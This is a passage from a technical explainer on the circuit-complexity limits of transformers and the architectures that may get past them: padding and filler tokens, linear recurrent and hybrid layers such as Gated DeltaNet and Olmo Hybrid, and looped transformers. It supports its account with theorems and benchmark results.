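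A full search visits each vertex at most once, so each extra stage adds at most ten vertices to the long chain.

The formula and the circuit argument are compatible. If constant-length attempts had a success rate p of at least 1/n^c on every input, polynomially many of them would almost surely include a correct one. If a constant-depth circuit could also check the answers, the problem would be in TC0. So for a problem outside TC0 whose answers such a circuit can check, p must shrink faster than any inverse polynomial in n on some inputs. This argument does not apply when checking an answer involves running a program, because the program can perform serial steps that the network lacks.

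Good checks matter in practice too. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming problems to each of five inexpensive models. With one answer per problem, the models solved 419 out of 500. When each model wrote three programs per problem and chose one, the total fell to 376, largely because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples instead raised the total to 453.

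The mathematics problems had no such check, and voting and judging did about equally well on them. Outside programming, a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 beat every cheaper model given extra attempts. It scored 95% on mathematics, compared with 87% for the best cheaper model, and 92.5% on multi-step tasks in everyday apps, compared with 51%.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. On a real benchmark, p varies widely, and attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more parallel compute.

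Longer chains aren't always better, however. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains for the same question and found that the shortest were usually the most accurate. On mathematics, choosing the shortest chains raised average accuracy by 2 to 16 points over choosing at random. This is consistent with a minimum useful length, since a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. When researchers control the length, the result can reverse. In the Serial Scaling Hypothesis paper, Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains beat majority voting with the same token budget.

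Parallel and serial computation also combine well. *PaCoRe* (2026) runs many chains at once, condenses their findings into short messages and uses those to start another round. Each extra round adds serial depth, unlike a simple vote among chains. With this method and about two million tokens' worth of computation, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.5% on the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, against 93.2% for GPT-5.

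### What padding can add

Padding tokens offer another way to compute in parallel. They all pass through the layers together, and each gives the network another position to store and combine values. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

The upper limit follows from the earlier bound on a single pass, because adding n^k padding tokens only makes the input longer, and a polynomial in the padded length is still a polynomial in n.

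For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal use the fact that logical formulas can describe every problem in TC0. These formulas can state that something holds for some position, for all positions or for most pairs of positions. For example, the formula for whether any name occurs twice in a list of n names has two variables, i and j, so the transformer uses n² padding tokens, one for each pair of positions. Each token looks up the names at its two positions and compares them. Attention then checks whether any pair matched. A formula with k variables needs n^k padding tokens, and the number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula's parts are nested.

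The proof uses the same slightly idealised attention and normalisation as their earlier constructions. Like their method for graph connectivity, it needs more padding than a context window can hold. For a list of 1,000 items and a formula with three variables, it needs a billion tokens.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) reached TC0 by giving each gate and wire of a circuit its own padding token, so that two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. With constant precision, the same method gives exactly AC0. They also proved that padding lets these constant-precision transformers solve more problems, if each input length may have its own weights. Circuits of one fixed polynomial size can simulate all such transformers without padding, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits.

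Padding can make learning easier as well. London and Kanade's two-layer transformers learned parity with padding and apparently couldn't learn it without.

### Filler in language models

In early experiments in 2023, ordinary language models did no better when they wrote dots in place of a chain of thought than when they answered immediately. Small models could learn to use such filler, but only with special training.

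Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models can benefit from filler text. He gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Adding the numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both released before 2024, gained nothing.

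A reader objected that the prompt might explain the gain, because it told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, with the original explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler promised but not supplied | 45.8% |

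For this model and dataset, the wording clearly isn't the cause. The filler might still help in some way other than by providing room for computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, which depended heavily on the task, the type of filler and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In one multiplication test, filler helped even when the researchers stopped its positions from attending to the question. Those positions can't have been processing the problem, so the filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention.

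There is better evidence on other tasks that models use filler for computation. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They then copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question into the model's processing of another. The first question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, although the model gave that answer only 6% of the time. The filler positions therefore carried information about the specific problem. Intermediate results also appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions, as one would expect if filler adds width and not depth.

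These experiments support the idea that trained models can use extra positions for parallel computation. They don't test the TC0 theorem, which concerns much larger problems and far more padding. Greenblatt's gains may come entirely from better arithmetic. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of his problems, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap to that score. With more filler, accuracy levelled off at around 51% and slipped slightly when the model counted to 3,000. A plateau fits the theory, but very long filler may also confuse the model.

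Training models to use filler has given mixed results. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't produce a lasting benefit in Qwen3-235B, while *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can learn to use blocks of filler as a workspace.

### Why many diffusion steps may count as few

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it gradually in steps, each starting from the result of the last. Liu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, even a thousand of these steps add only a constant amount of serial depth.

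Their theorem concerns a network whose single pass lies in TC0. If a diffusion model built on this network gives the right answer with a fixed margin over every wrong one, then the task itself is in TC0, however many steps the model takes. The proof relies on an earlier bound on how far the model's output distribution is from the one it should produce:

error ≤ c · [(d/T) · (log T)³ + ε · √(log T)]

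Here T is the number of steps, c is a constant, and ε measures how inaccurately the network estimates the direction that removes noise. The intrinsic dimension d is roughly the number of independent ways a solution can vary. If d doesn't grow with the problem and ε is small enough, a fixed number of steps is enough to bring the error below 1/2. A fixed number of TC0 steps is still in TC0, and a majority vote with built-in random bits removes the randomness, as in the proof about voting.

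The theorem doesn't apply if the solutions' dimension grows too quickly with the problem, or if the network is badly trained or has learned something other than the standard denoising task. It also doesn't apply if turning the model's output into a final answer takes more than a fixed amount of computation. It may therefore not cover a diffusion model that fills in a long written argument. The result is most relevant to forecasts about models that produce a short answer directly, where adding denoising steps is a poor substitute for a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues note that diffusion language models have performed about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, though this doesn't show that the theorem is the reason.

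### The minimum wait

If a task needs at least T tokens in sequence and the model writes v tokens per second, the user waits at least

T / v seconds

More chips can run more attempts or serve more users, but they don't shorten a chain whose steps must run one after another. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes about 2.8 hours, and running a thousand copies of the model doesn't make it faster. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes about 17 minutes.

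Liu and colleagues calculate that a model with 96 layers needs 96 rounds of computation to process a 32,768-token text in training, but about 3.1 million to write a text of the same length.

Most tasks mix serial and parallel parts. Amdahl's law states that if a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence, p processors speed up the task by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

If a fifth of a task's work must be done serially (s = 0.2), a hundred processors make the task 4.8 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 5 times faster. Methods like PaCoRe benefit from a small s. At 100 tokens per second, generating two million tokens one after another would take 5.6 hours. Generating them in four rounds of parallel chains, each at most 20,000 tokens long, would take about 13 minutes.

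Chips can still shorten the wait by raising v. Liu and colleagues call for faster sequential processors and mention Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which keep data close to the processors. Splitting each layer across several chips also helps, until communication between the chips cancels the time saved. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This works best when the next tokens are easy to guess.

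Forecasters should therefore predict price and waiting time separately. A larger supply of chips may make long reasoning much cheaper without making it much faster. For most tasks, nobody knows the smallest possible T, so today's waiting times are not a reliable guide to the minimum waiting time.

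## Recurrent layers that carry a state from token to token

A different kind of network could shorten the chain of thought itself. A transformer has to write out the order of the five shuffled cards as it goes because, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can track it silently. A recurrent neural network, the standard design for language before the transformer, can track the cards without writing anything. Each of its layers keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and updates it at every token:

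h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for token t and f is a small nonlinear network. If the state records which of the 120 orders the cards are in, f only has to look up the order that the next shuffle produces.

### The parallelism trade-off

Carrying a state from token to token also made recurrent networks slow to train. A layer can't compute h_1000 before it has h_999, so a text of 65,536 tokens takes 65,536 sequential steps, and most of a training chip's processors sit idle. A transformer with 80 layers processes the same text in 80 sequential steps. Laboratories chose the network they could train on far more text, and accepted that a single pass is limited to TC0.

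*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this trade-off by the depth of circuits whose gates have a limited number of inputs, as in real hardware. For a transformer, this depth grows with log n, where n is the context length, and log n is 16 to 20 for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens. For a classical recurrent network with log-precision numbers, the best known circuits have a depth on the order of (log n)², which is 256 to 400 at those lengths. Much shallower circuits would be surprising, because such a network can solve an L-complete problem, and nobody has found shallower circuits for any L-complete problem. With polynomially many bits per number, a recurrent network can solve P-complete problems, so it probably can't be parallelised well.

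### Linear updates

A linear recurrent layer avoids most of this cost by leaving the nonlinearity out of the update:

S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + B_t

The matrices A_t and B_t may depend on the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row then amount to a single update of the same form:

A₂(A₁S + B₁) + B₂ = (A₂A₁)S + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

One pair of matrices therefore summarises the effect of any stretch of text, and a chip can combine neighbouring stretches in pairs, as with the shuffles. For 65,536 tokens, 16 rounds of pairing give the final state, and about as many more give the intermediate states. A series of nonlinear updates generally has no such short summary. The network still needs nonlinear functions, but it applies them between the recurrent layers, to each position separately.

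When the model generates text, a recurrent layer needs only its latest state, so the work per token doesn't grow with the context. An attention layer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

### Why Mamba cannot track the cards

Whether a linear layer can track state depends on the form of A_t. In S4, an early design, A is the same matrix for every token. In Mamba, its best-known successor, A_t depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that with log precision and a fixed number of layers, both designs stay within TC0, like transformers. Neither can therefore track the cards if TC0 ≠ NC1.

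Unrolling the update shows why. The state after token t is a sum with one term for each earlier token, and each term contains the product of all the matrices A since that token. Threshold circuits can add up the terms in constant depth, so only the products could need more depth. In S4 each product is a power of one matrix, and in Mamba it is a separate product of ordinary numbers for each entry of the state. Threshold circuits can compute both in constant depth. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, unlike the shuffles. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the TC0 bound to numbers with polynomially many bits.

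The remedy is to make A_t a full matrix that depends on the current token. A single layer can then simulate any finite automaton, because A_t can be the automaton's transition table for the current symbol, written as a matrix of zeros and ones. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this on A5, the group of 60 rearrangements. With one layer, both full-matrix models and classical recurrent networks learned the task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

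The same happened with another group of 60 elements that has a solution in TC0, so the bound can't fully explain the result. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer, and often needed fewer. They may be better at approximate tracking even though the same bound applies to all three.

According to the paper, applying such results to everyday tasks requires care, because a task's difficulty may depend on how its input is written. Tracking a chessboard is as hard as tracking the cards if the text gives only the start and end square of each move. It may be easier in standard chess notation, which also names the piece.

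### How a reflection flips a bit

Full matrices are expensive. Multiplying a d × d state by a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, uses matrices for which d² is enough. The update below is for Gated DeltaNet, in the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmo Hybrid*:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

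The state S_t works as a table that stores value vectors v under unit-length key vectors k. Multiplying S_t by a query q_t reads out what the table holds under q_t. The bracket multiplies the content under k_t by 1 − 2β_t and changes nothing else. That content stays the same when β_t is 0, is erased when β_t is ½ and changes sign when β_t is 1. The factor α_t can shrink everything in the table, and the last term writes the new value.

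The factor 1 − 2β_t is an eigenvalue, a number by which a matrix multiplies every vector along a particular direction. The original Gated DeltaNet uses β_t instead of 2β_t, so its eigenvalues are never negative, and it can erase the part of the state along that direction but not reverse its sign.

Parity shows what this rules out. Let the state be (1, 0) when the number of ones so far is even and (0, 1) when it is odd. A start token writes (1, 0). After that the layer writes nothing new and doesn't fade. For a 0 it sets β to 0, which changes nothing. For a 1 it sets β to 1 and k to (1, −1)/√2. With semicolons between the rows of a matrix,

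I − 2kkᵀ = [1 0; 0 1] − [1 −1; −1 1] = [0 1; 1 0]

This is a reflection that swaps the two entries. On the string 1101 the state goes

(1, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 0) → (1, 0) → (0, 1)

and ends on "odd", which is right for three ones. Without the factor of 2, the matrix is ½[1 1; 1 1]. It turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (½, ½), so the first 1 destroys the information.

In the actual layer, α and β stay strictly below 1, so each flip is slightly incomplete. With β = 0.999 and no fading, each flip keeps 99.8% of the difference between the two entries. After 1,000 ones, about 13.5% of the original difference is left, which is still readable, but after 10,000 only two billionths of it is left.

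*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that any linear recurrent network with a fixed number of bits per number can compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd) at every input length only if some update matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Without such an eigenvalue, the state settles down or keeps growing as the network reads a string of ones, while the right answer alternates between odd and even. If the precision can grow with the input, a layer could count the ones instead, but it would then have to work out whether a large number is odd.

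The models were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256. On parity, Mamba and DeltaNet did no better than guessing with the original range of eigenvalues. With negative eigenvalues, the best of three runs was perfect for both. On modular arithmetic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the change raised DeltaNet's score from 0.31 to 0.97 but Mamba's only from 0.10 to 0.24, probably because Mamba's matrices were still diagonal.

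For the cards, a key with 1/√2 and −1/√2 in two positions swaps the cards in those positions. One layer can therefore follow any list of swaps, and a one-layer DeltaNet learned to do so. A shuffle of five cards may take four swaps, too many for one update. When each token stood for a whole shuffle, every model was already failing on sequences shorter than 30 shuffles. When each shuffle was spread over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 50 shuffles. Anyone forecasting what such a layer can do therefore has to consider how many tokens the text uses for each change.

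Linear layers still fall short of classical recurrent networks. In one experiment by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, models had to follow edges through a graph whose nodes appeared in order. All the models learned this for graphs of up to 100 nodes, but only the classical nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect up to 300.

### Poor recall from a fixed-size state

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness to attention. Suppose a model reads a list of m random bits and then has to report the bit at a given position. There are 2^m possible lists, so if the state has fewer than m bits, two different lists must lead to the same state. The model then gives the same answer for both lists at a position where they differ, and one of those answers is wrong. An attention layer can look the bit up in the original text. Copying a long passage is hard for recurrent networks for the same reason.

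Keys in a recurrent layer begin to interfere with each other well before the state runs out of bits. In Olmo Hybrid, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 550,000 numbers, or nearly nine million bits, enough in principle to hold a long document. But each head has keys of length 96, so a head can store at most 96 arbitrary values without interference. In a small test by Merrill and colleagues, a pure Gated DeltaNet model recalled the right bit 83% of the time from a list of 64 and 68% of the time from a list of 128, where guessing gives 50%. A transformer was nearly perfect at both lengths.

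### What hybrids can express

A hybrid model contains both kinds of layer. The table compares them for a fixed number of layers. The failures on the cards are conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1. The function log* n is the number of times you take the logarithm of n to get down to 1, and it is at most 5 for any conceivable text.

| Layers | Circuit depth, up to a constant | Tracks five cards | Recalls from a list of any length |
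|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | log n | No | Yes |
| S4 or Mamba | log n | No | No |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | log n · log* n | Yes | No |
| Classical recurrent, log precision | (log n)² | Yes | No |
| Attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | log n · log* n | Yes | Yes |

Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can also solve a problem, called state-based recall, that neither part can solve alone. A program stores a long list of bits, keeps five positions in the variables a to e, and swaps the variables' values many times. The task is to find the bit at the position that a holds after the swaps. A transformer can't follow the swaps if TC0 ≠ NC1, and a recurrent network can't store the list. A hybrid can track the swaps first and then look up the bit, or look up all five bits first and then track the swaps.

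With polynomially many padding tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, while padded transformers can solve only problems in TC0. Tracking five cards through a series of shuffles is NC1-complete, so the attention layers can translate any NC1 problem into a list of shuffles, using the padding as workspace, and the recurrent layers can then compose them.

Results from small trained models closely matched the theory. The hybrid was essentially perfect on state-based recall at every size tested, while the transformer and the pure recurrent model got worse as the problems grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid scored 57% with 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%. The training data helped the models because it included checks that revealed the values of variables partway through.

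Some evidence suggests that hybrid language models divide the work similarly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers build the query and the attention layers perform the lookup, which resembles tracking the swaps first.

Recurrent layers are a poor substitute for attention when a task requires several lookups in a row. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), the task is to apply L functions one after another, with each function written out as a table in the prompt. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can do this at modest width. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers can't, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. For two functions, this means that one attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not enough at that width.

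But for two functions, the theorem applies only when the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the precision is at most n^(1/1024). If this product is 10,000, which is small for a language model, the prompt would need at least 10^4096 tokens. The result shows that linear layers can't replace attention in general, but we can't use it to predict failures in any real hybrid.

### Olmo Hybrid as a test

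Merrill and colleagues used this theory to choose an architecture for a language model. They argue that designers should make a network as expressive as they can while keeping it trainable at scale. This amounts to a forecast that hybrids will beat transformers, although the theorems don't establish by how much.

The comparison model is Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three out of four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. It has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and trained at about the same speed on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

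The other scores were mixed at first. Mid-training, a further stage on selected data, brought the hybrid ahead in all five main categories.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
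| Free-text answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid's weaker early results on code fit poorly with the theory, because following the variables in a program is the theory's main example of what transformers can't do. On LBPP, a coding test kept out of model development, the pretrained hybrid scored 2.9 and the transformer scored 6.3. After mid-training, the two models were level.

On RULER, a long-context test, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gap arose because the two models were adapted to long texts by different methods. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3.

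### Did expressivity cause the gain?

One pair of large models can't separate the architecture from small differences in training. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data, and measured the loss at five points in each run. They fitted the usual scaling law,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

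where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. This lets the hybrid reach the same data term, B/D^β, with (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times fewer tokens. Their full projection is a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters, rising to 1.9 times at 70 billion.

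The evidence for the saving is good but not overwhelming. When the exponents were free to vary, the intervals for the individual coefficients mostly overlapped. At a budget of 10^22 operations, the hybrid's projected loss was 0.042 lower, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

Comparing different hybrids helps test the explanation. The figures below are in bits per byte (lower is better) on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks.

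| Model | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid lagged behind the Gated DeltaNet hybrids, as expected if expressivity matters. But removing negative eigenvalues did no harm, even though the same change had ruined the hybrid's ability to track state in the synthetic tests. Models of the same nominal size differ somewhat in parameter count, but this can't explain the result, because removing negative eigenvalues doesn't change the number of parameters.

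Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, all from rival developers, also use related layers with only non-negative eigenvalues. Kimi Linear scored 90.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, higher than Olmo Hybrid, but it is a much larger model with a different design and different training data.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the potential conflict with their theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet might be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues, which is an open question, or that the gain comes from some other benefit, such as more stable training. Being able to overwrite outdated entries in memory could also help. On present evidence, Gated DeltaNet layers make training more efficient, but nobody has shown that better state tracking is the reason.

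Their theoretical argument for a link treats language modelling as a huge collection of separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. A model learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens, T if it can express the task and a larger number T′ if it can't, because then it has to memorise many special cases. If both kinds of task eventually lower the loss equally, B is proportional to

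(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β

where ε is the share of tasks the architecture can't express. A more expressive network has a smaller ε, which lowers B but leaves the exponent unchanged, and the scaling study found exactly this pattern.

The pattern is weak evidence, because any improvement that saves a constant fraction of the data would look the same. The formula can also fit the measured gap in B with very different numbers. Assuming the hybrid can express every task, the gap would follow if transformers couldn't express 8% of tasks and needed 100 times as many tokens for each of those. It would also follow if they couldn't express 1% of tasks and needed about 180,000 times as many tokens for each. Nobody has measured the share of tasks or the number of extra tokens for real text.

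### Reasoning after post-training

The advantage shrank or reversed once the models learned to write out their reasoning. After training on long reasoning traces, Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 80.5 to 74.9 on MMLU but trailed 66.2 to 69.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 65.5 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The developers then trained both models to answer without a long chain of reasoning, and both scored 6.7 on AIME. After a final stage that trained them to prefer the better of two answers, the hybrid scored 10.1 and Olmo 3 scored 23.5.

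Theory gives no strong reason to expect a lead here, because a transformer can already track state by writing it down. Practical explanations are also possible, since the developers had designed the training data for Olmo 3 and the hybrid was unusually sensitive to the software that ran it. Its scores dropped sharply under the default settings. Storing the recurrent state with 32 bits per number largely fixed this, which suggests that rounding errors had built up from token to token.

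*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compared the same two model families on tasks that combine state tracking with recall. On the baseline task, the transformer without written reasoning consistently beat its hybrid counterpart. Both reasoning versions solved every small arithmetic problem in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, but on much larger problems the transformer got 56% right and the hybrid 30%. The hybrid did better at simulating a strict sequence of collisions, and possibly at matching brackets. These results don't support a forecast that hybrids will reason better in general.

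Hybrids may affect reasoning more by reducing the memory and compute it needs. At a context of 32,000 tokens, full attention in the style of Olmo 3 stores 512 megabytes per layer for each text, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte. Merrill and colleagues estimated that generating 1.7 million answers of up to 32,000 tokens for reinforcement learning would take about 74,000 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,000 with the hybrid, or 59,000 if the hybrid used the more reliable software settings. The saving would probably be smaller relative to other transformers, because many of them, unlike Olmo 3 7B, share keys and values between heads.

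## Looping layers to compute longer before each token

Recurrent layers pass a state from each token to the next, whereas a looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly on the same text, passing a state from each run to the next. This lets the model compute for longer before it writes a token, without storing more weights. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

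### Inside a looped transformer

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers, the prelude P, turn the tokens x into vectors e. Four layers, the core R, repeat r times. Two more layers, the coda C, turn the final state into a prediction:

e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

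s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

probabilities of the next token = C(s_r)

The state s has one vector for every position, so each loop updates all positions at once. The core also receives e in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which needs its data at every step. Starting from noise encourages the model to converge to the same result from any starting state.

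With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. The model can stop looping once its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next. Stopping early lowered its score on MT-Bench, a chat test, only from 5.63 to 5.56. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of models that learn during training how much depth to use and use four loops by default.

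Looping saves parameters but not arithmetic. Huginn's looped core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model has 2 billion, so with 32 loops it does as much arithmetic per token as a standard model with 1.5 × 32 + 2 = 50 billion parameters. The loops must also run one after another.

Looping can also increase memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard software stores separate attention keys and values for each layer in each loop. At 32 loops, Huginn would need as much of this memory as a 132-layer model. Geiping and colleagues found that it could keep the entries from just four loops and overwrite the rest without lowering its MT-Bench score. That would reduce the memory to what a 20-layer model needs.

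Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is another way to reason without writing. It feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that each step lengthens the context, whereas looping does not.

### Loops and parallel computation

TC^d is the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth on the order of (log n)^d, where n is the input length. When d is 0, this is TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and on the order of (log n)^d loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. For an input of a million tokens, that is about 20 loops when d is 1 and 400 when d is 2, times an unknown constant.

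The upper limit holds because each loop fits into a threshold circuit of constant depth, and stacking (log n)^d of these gives a circuit in TC^d. To reach this limit, the transformer first translates its problem into a circuit. This translation reduces to graph connectivity, which a logarithmic number of loops can solve. The transformer then evaluates the circuit level by level, using a constant number of loops for each level.

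Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve in a time bounded by some power of log n. If NC is smaller than P, no number of loops bounded by a power of log n is enough to evaluate every circuit, because some circuits are deep and the number of loops has to grow with the depth.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can simulate T written steps of chain of thought with T loops, given a scratchpad. They describe chain of thought as a loop that adds one token per iteration, whereas a looped transformer can update many positions per iteration.

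*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows when looping helps. It represents a task as a graph in which nodes are small computations and edges carry results between them. Chain of thought can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes. A looped transformer can evaluate all nodes at the same depth together, so the number of loops it needs is proportional only to the length of the longest path. The tree of card swaps is one such graph, with many nodes but short paths.

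They also proved a limit on short chains. A chain of (log n)^k tokens can be divided into (log n)^(k−1) blocks of log n tokens each. Each block fits into a TC0 circuit by Li and colleagues' argument, so the whole chain fits into TC^(k−1). Looping (log n)^k times reaches all of TC^k. Looping is therefore strictly more powerful at these lengths if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which nobody has proved. Their loops need vectors that grow with the input, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use padding. Their results also hold for Coconut, which they found harder to train.

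Their small trained models fit the theory fairly well:

| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 shuffles | 0.8% with 4 loops, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% with 4 loops, 99.0% with 6 | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Edit distance between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

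The six loops used for 64 shuffles match log₂ 64, as one would expect if the model had learned to combine the shuffles in pairs. For arithmetic and connectivity, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the problem size.

Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps understates how much computation looping takes, because each loop recomputes the whole text while a written step processes one token. If every shuffle is one token, six loops take 384 token updates, while reading the problem and writing 32 steps takes 96. Xu and Sato defend the comparison as a measure of waiting time, since chips have idle capacity when they generate one token at a time.

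### Where written steps have an advantage

Xu and Sato also found tasks that favour chain of thought. One is to estimate how many settings of some yes-or-no variables satisfy at least one of a long list of conditions, such as "a and b" or "c and not d". Random sampling gives good estimates, and a model that writes tokens can sample because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A looped model, as they define it, computes deterministically until it outputs part of its answer. In the experiments, chain of thought also sampled the valid ways to colour a graph more evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced the same few.

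The proof assumes that some randomised estimates have no efficient deterministic counterpart. Most complexity theorists expect the opposite, that efficient randomised algorithms can be made deterministic with at most a polynomial slowdown. In that case chain of thought might still need fewer steps, but the theorem would no longer apply. A real looped model can also write tokens between loops, so chain of thought's advantage may not matter much in practice.

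### What to forecast

Looping layers adds serial depth but no weights. Because a model stores most of its knowledge in its weights, looping should do little for recall. It should help most on tasks that need more dependent steps than one pass through the layers provides, but no more than the repeated passes provide in total.

Looping should replace long written traces only if the number of loops grows with the problem. With a fixed number of loops, a looped model is a deeper transformer of fixed depth, and a single pass stays in TC0. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens runs a chain of about 800,000 layers. A four-layer core would need 200,000 loops to match that before writing anything. At 32 loops, it runs 128 layers, fewer than the 80-layer model runs to write two tokens. For tasks that can be solved in logarithmic depth, such as the shuffles, a few dozen loops could still replace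 thousands of tokens.

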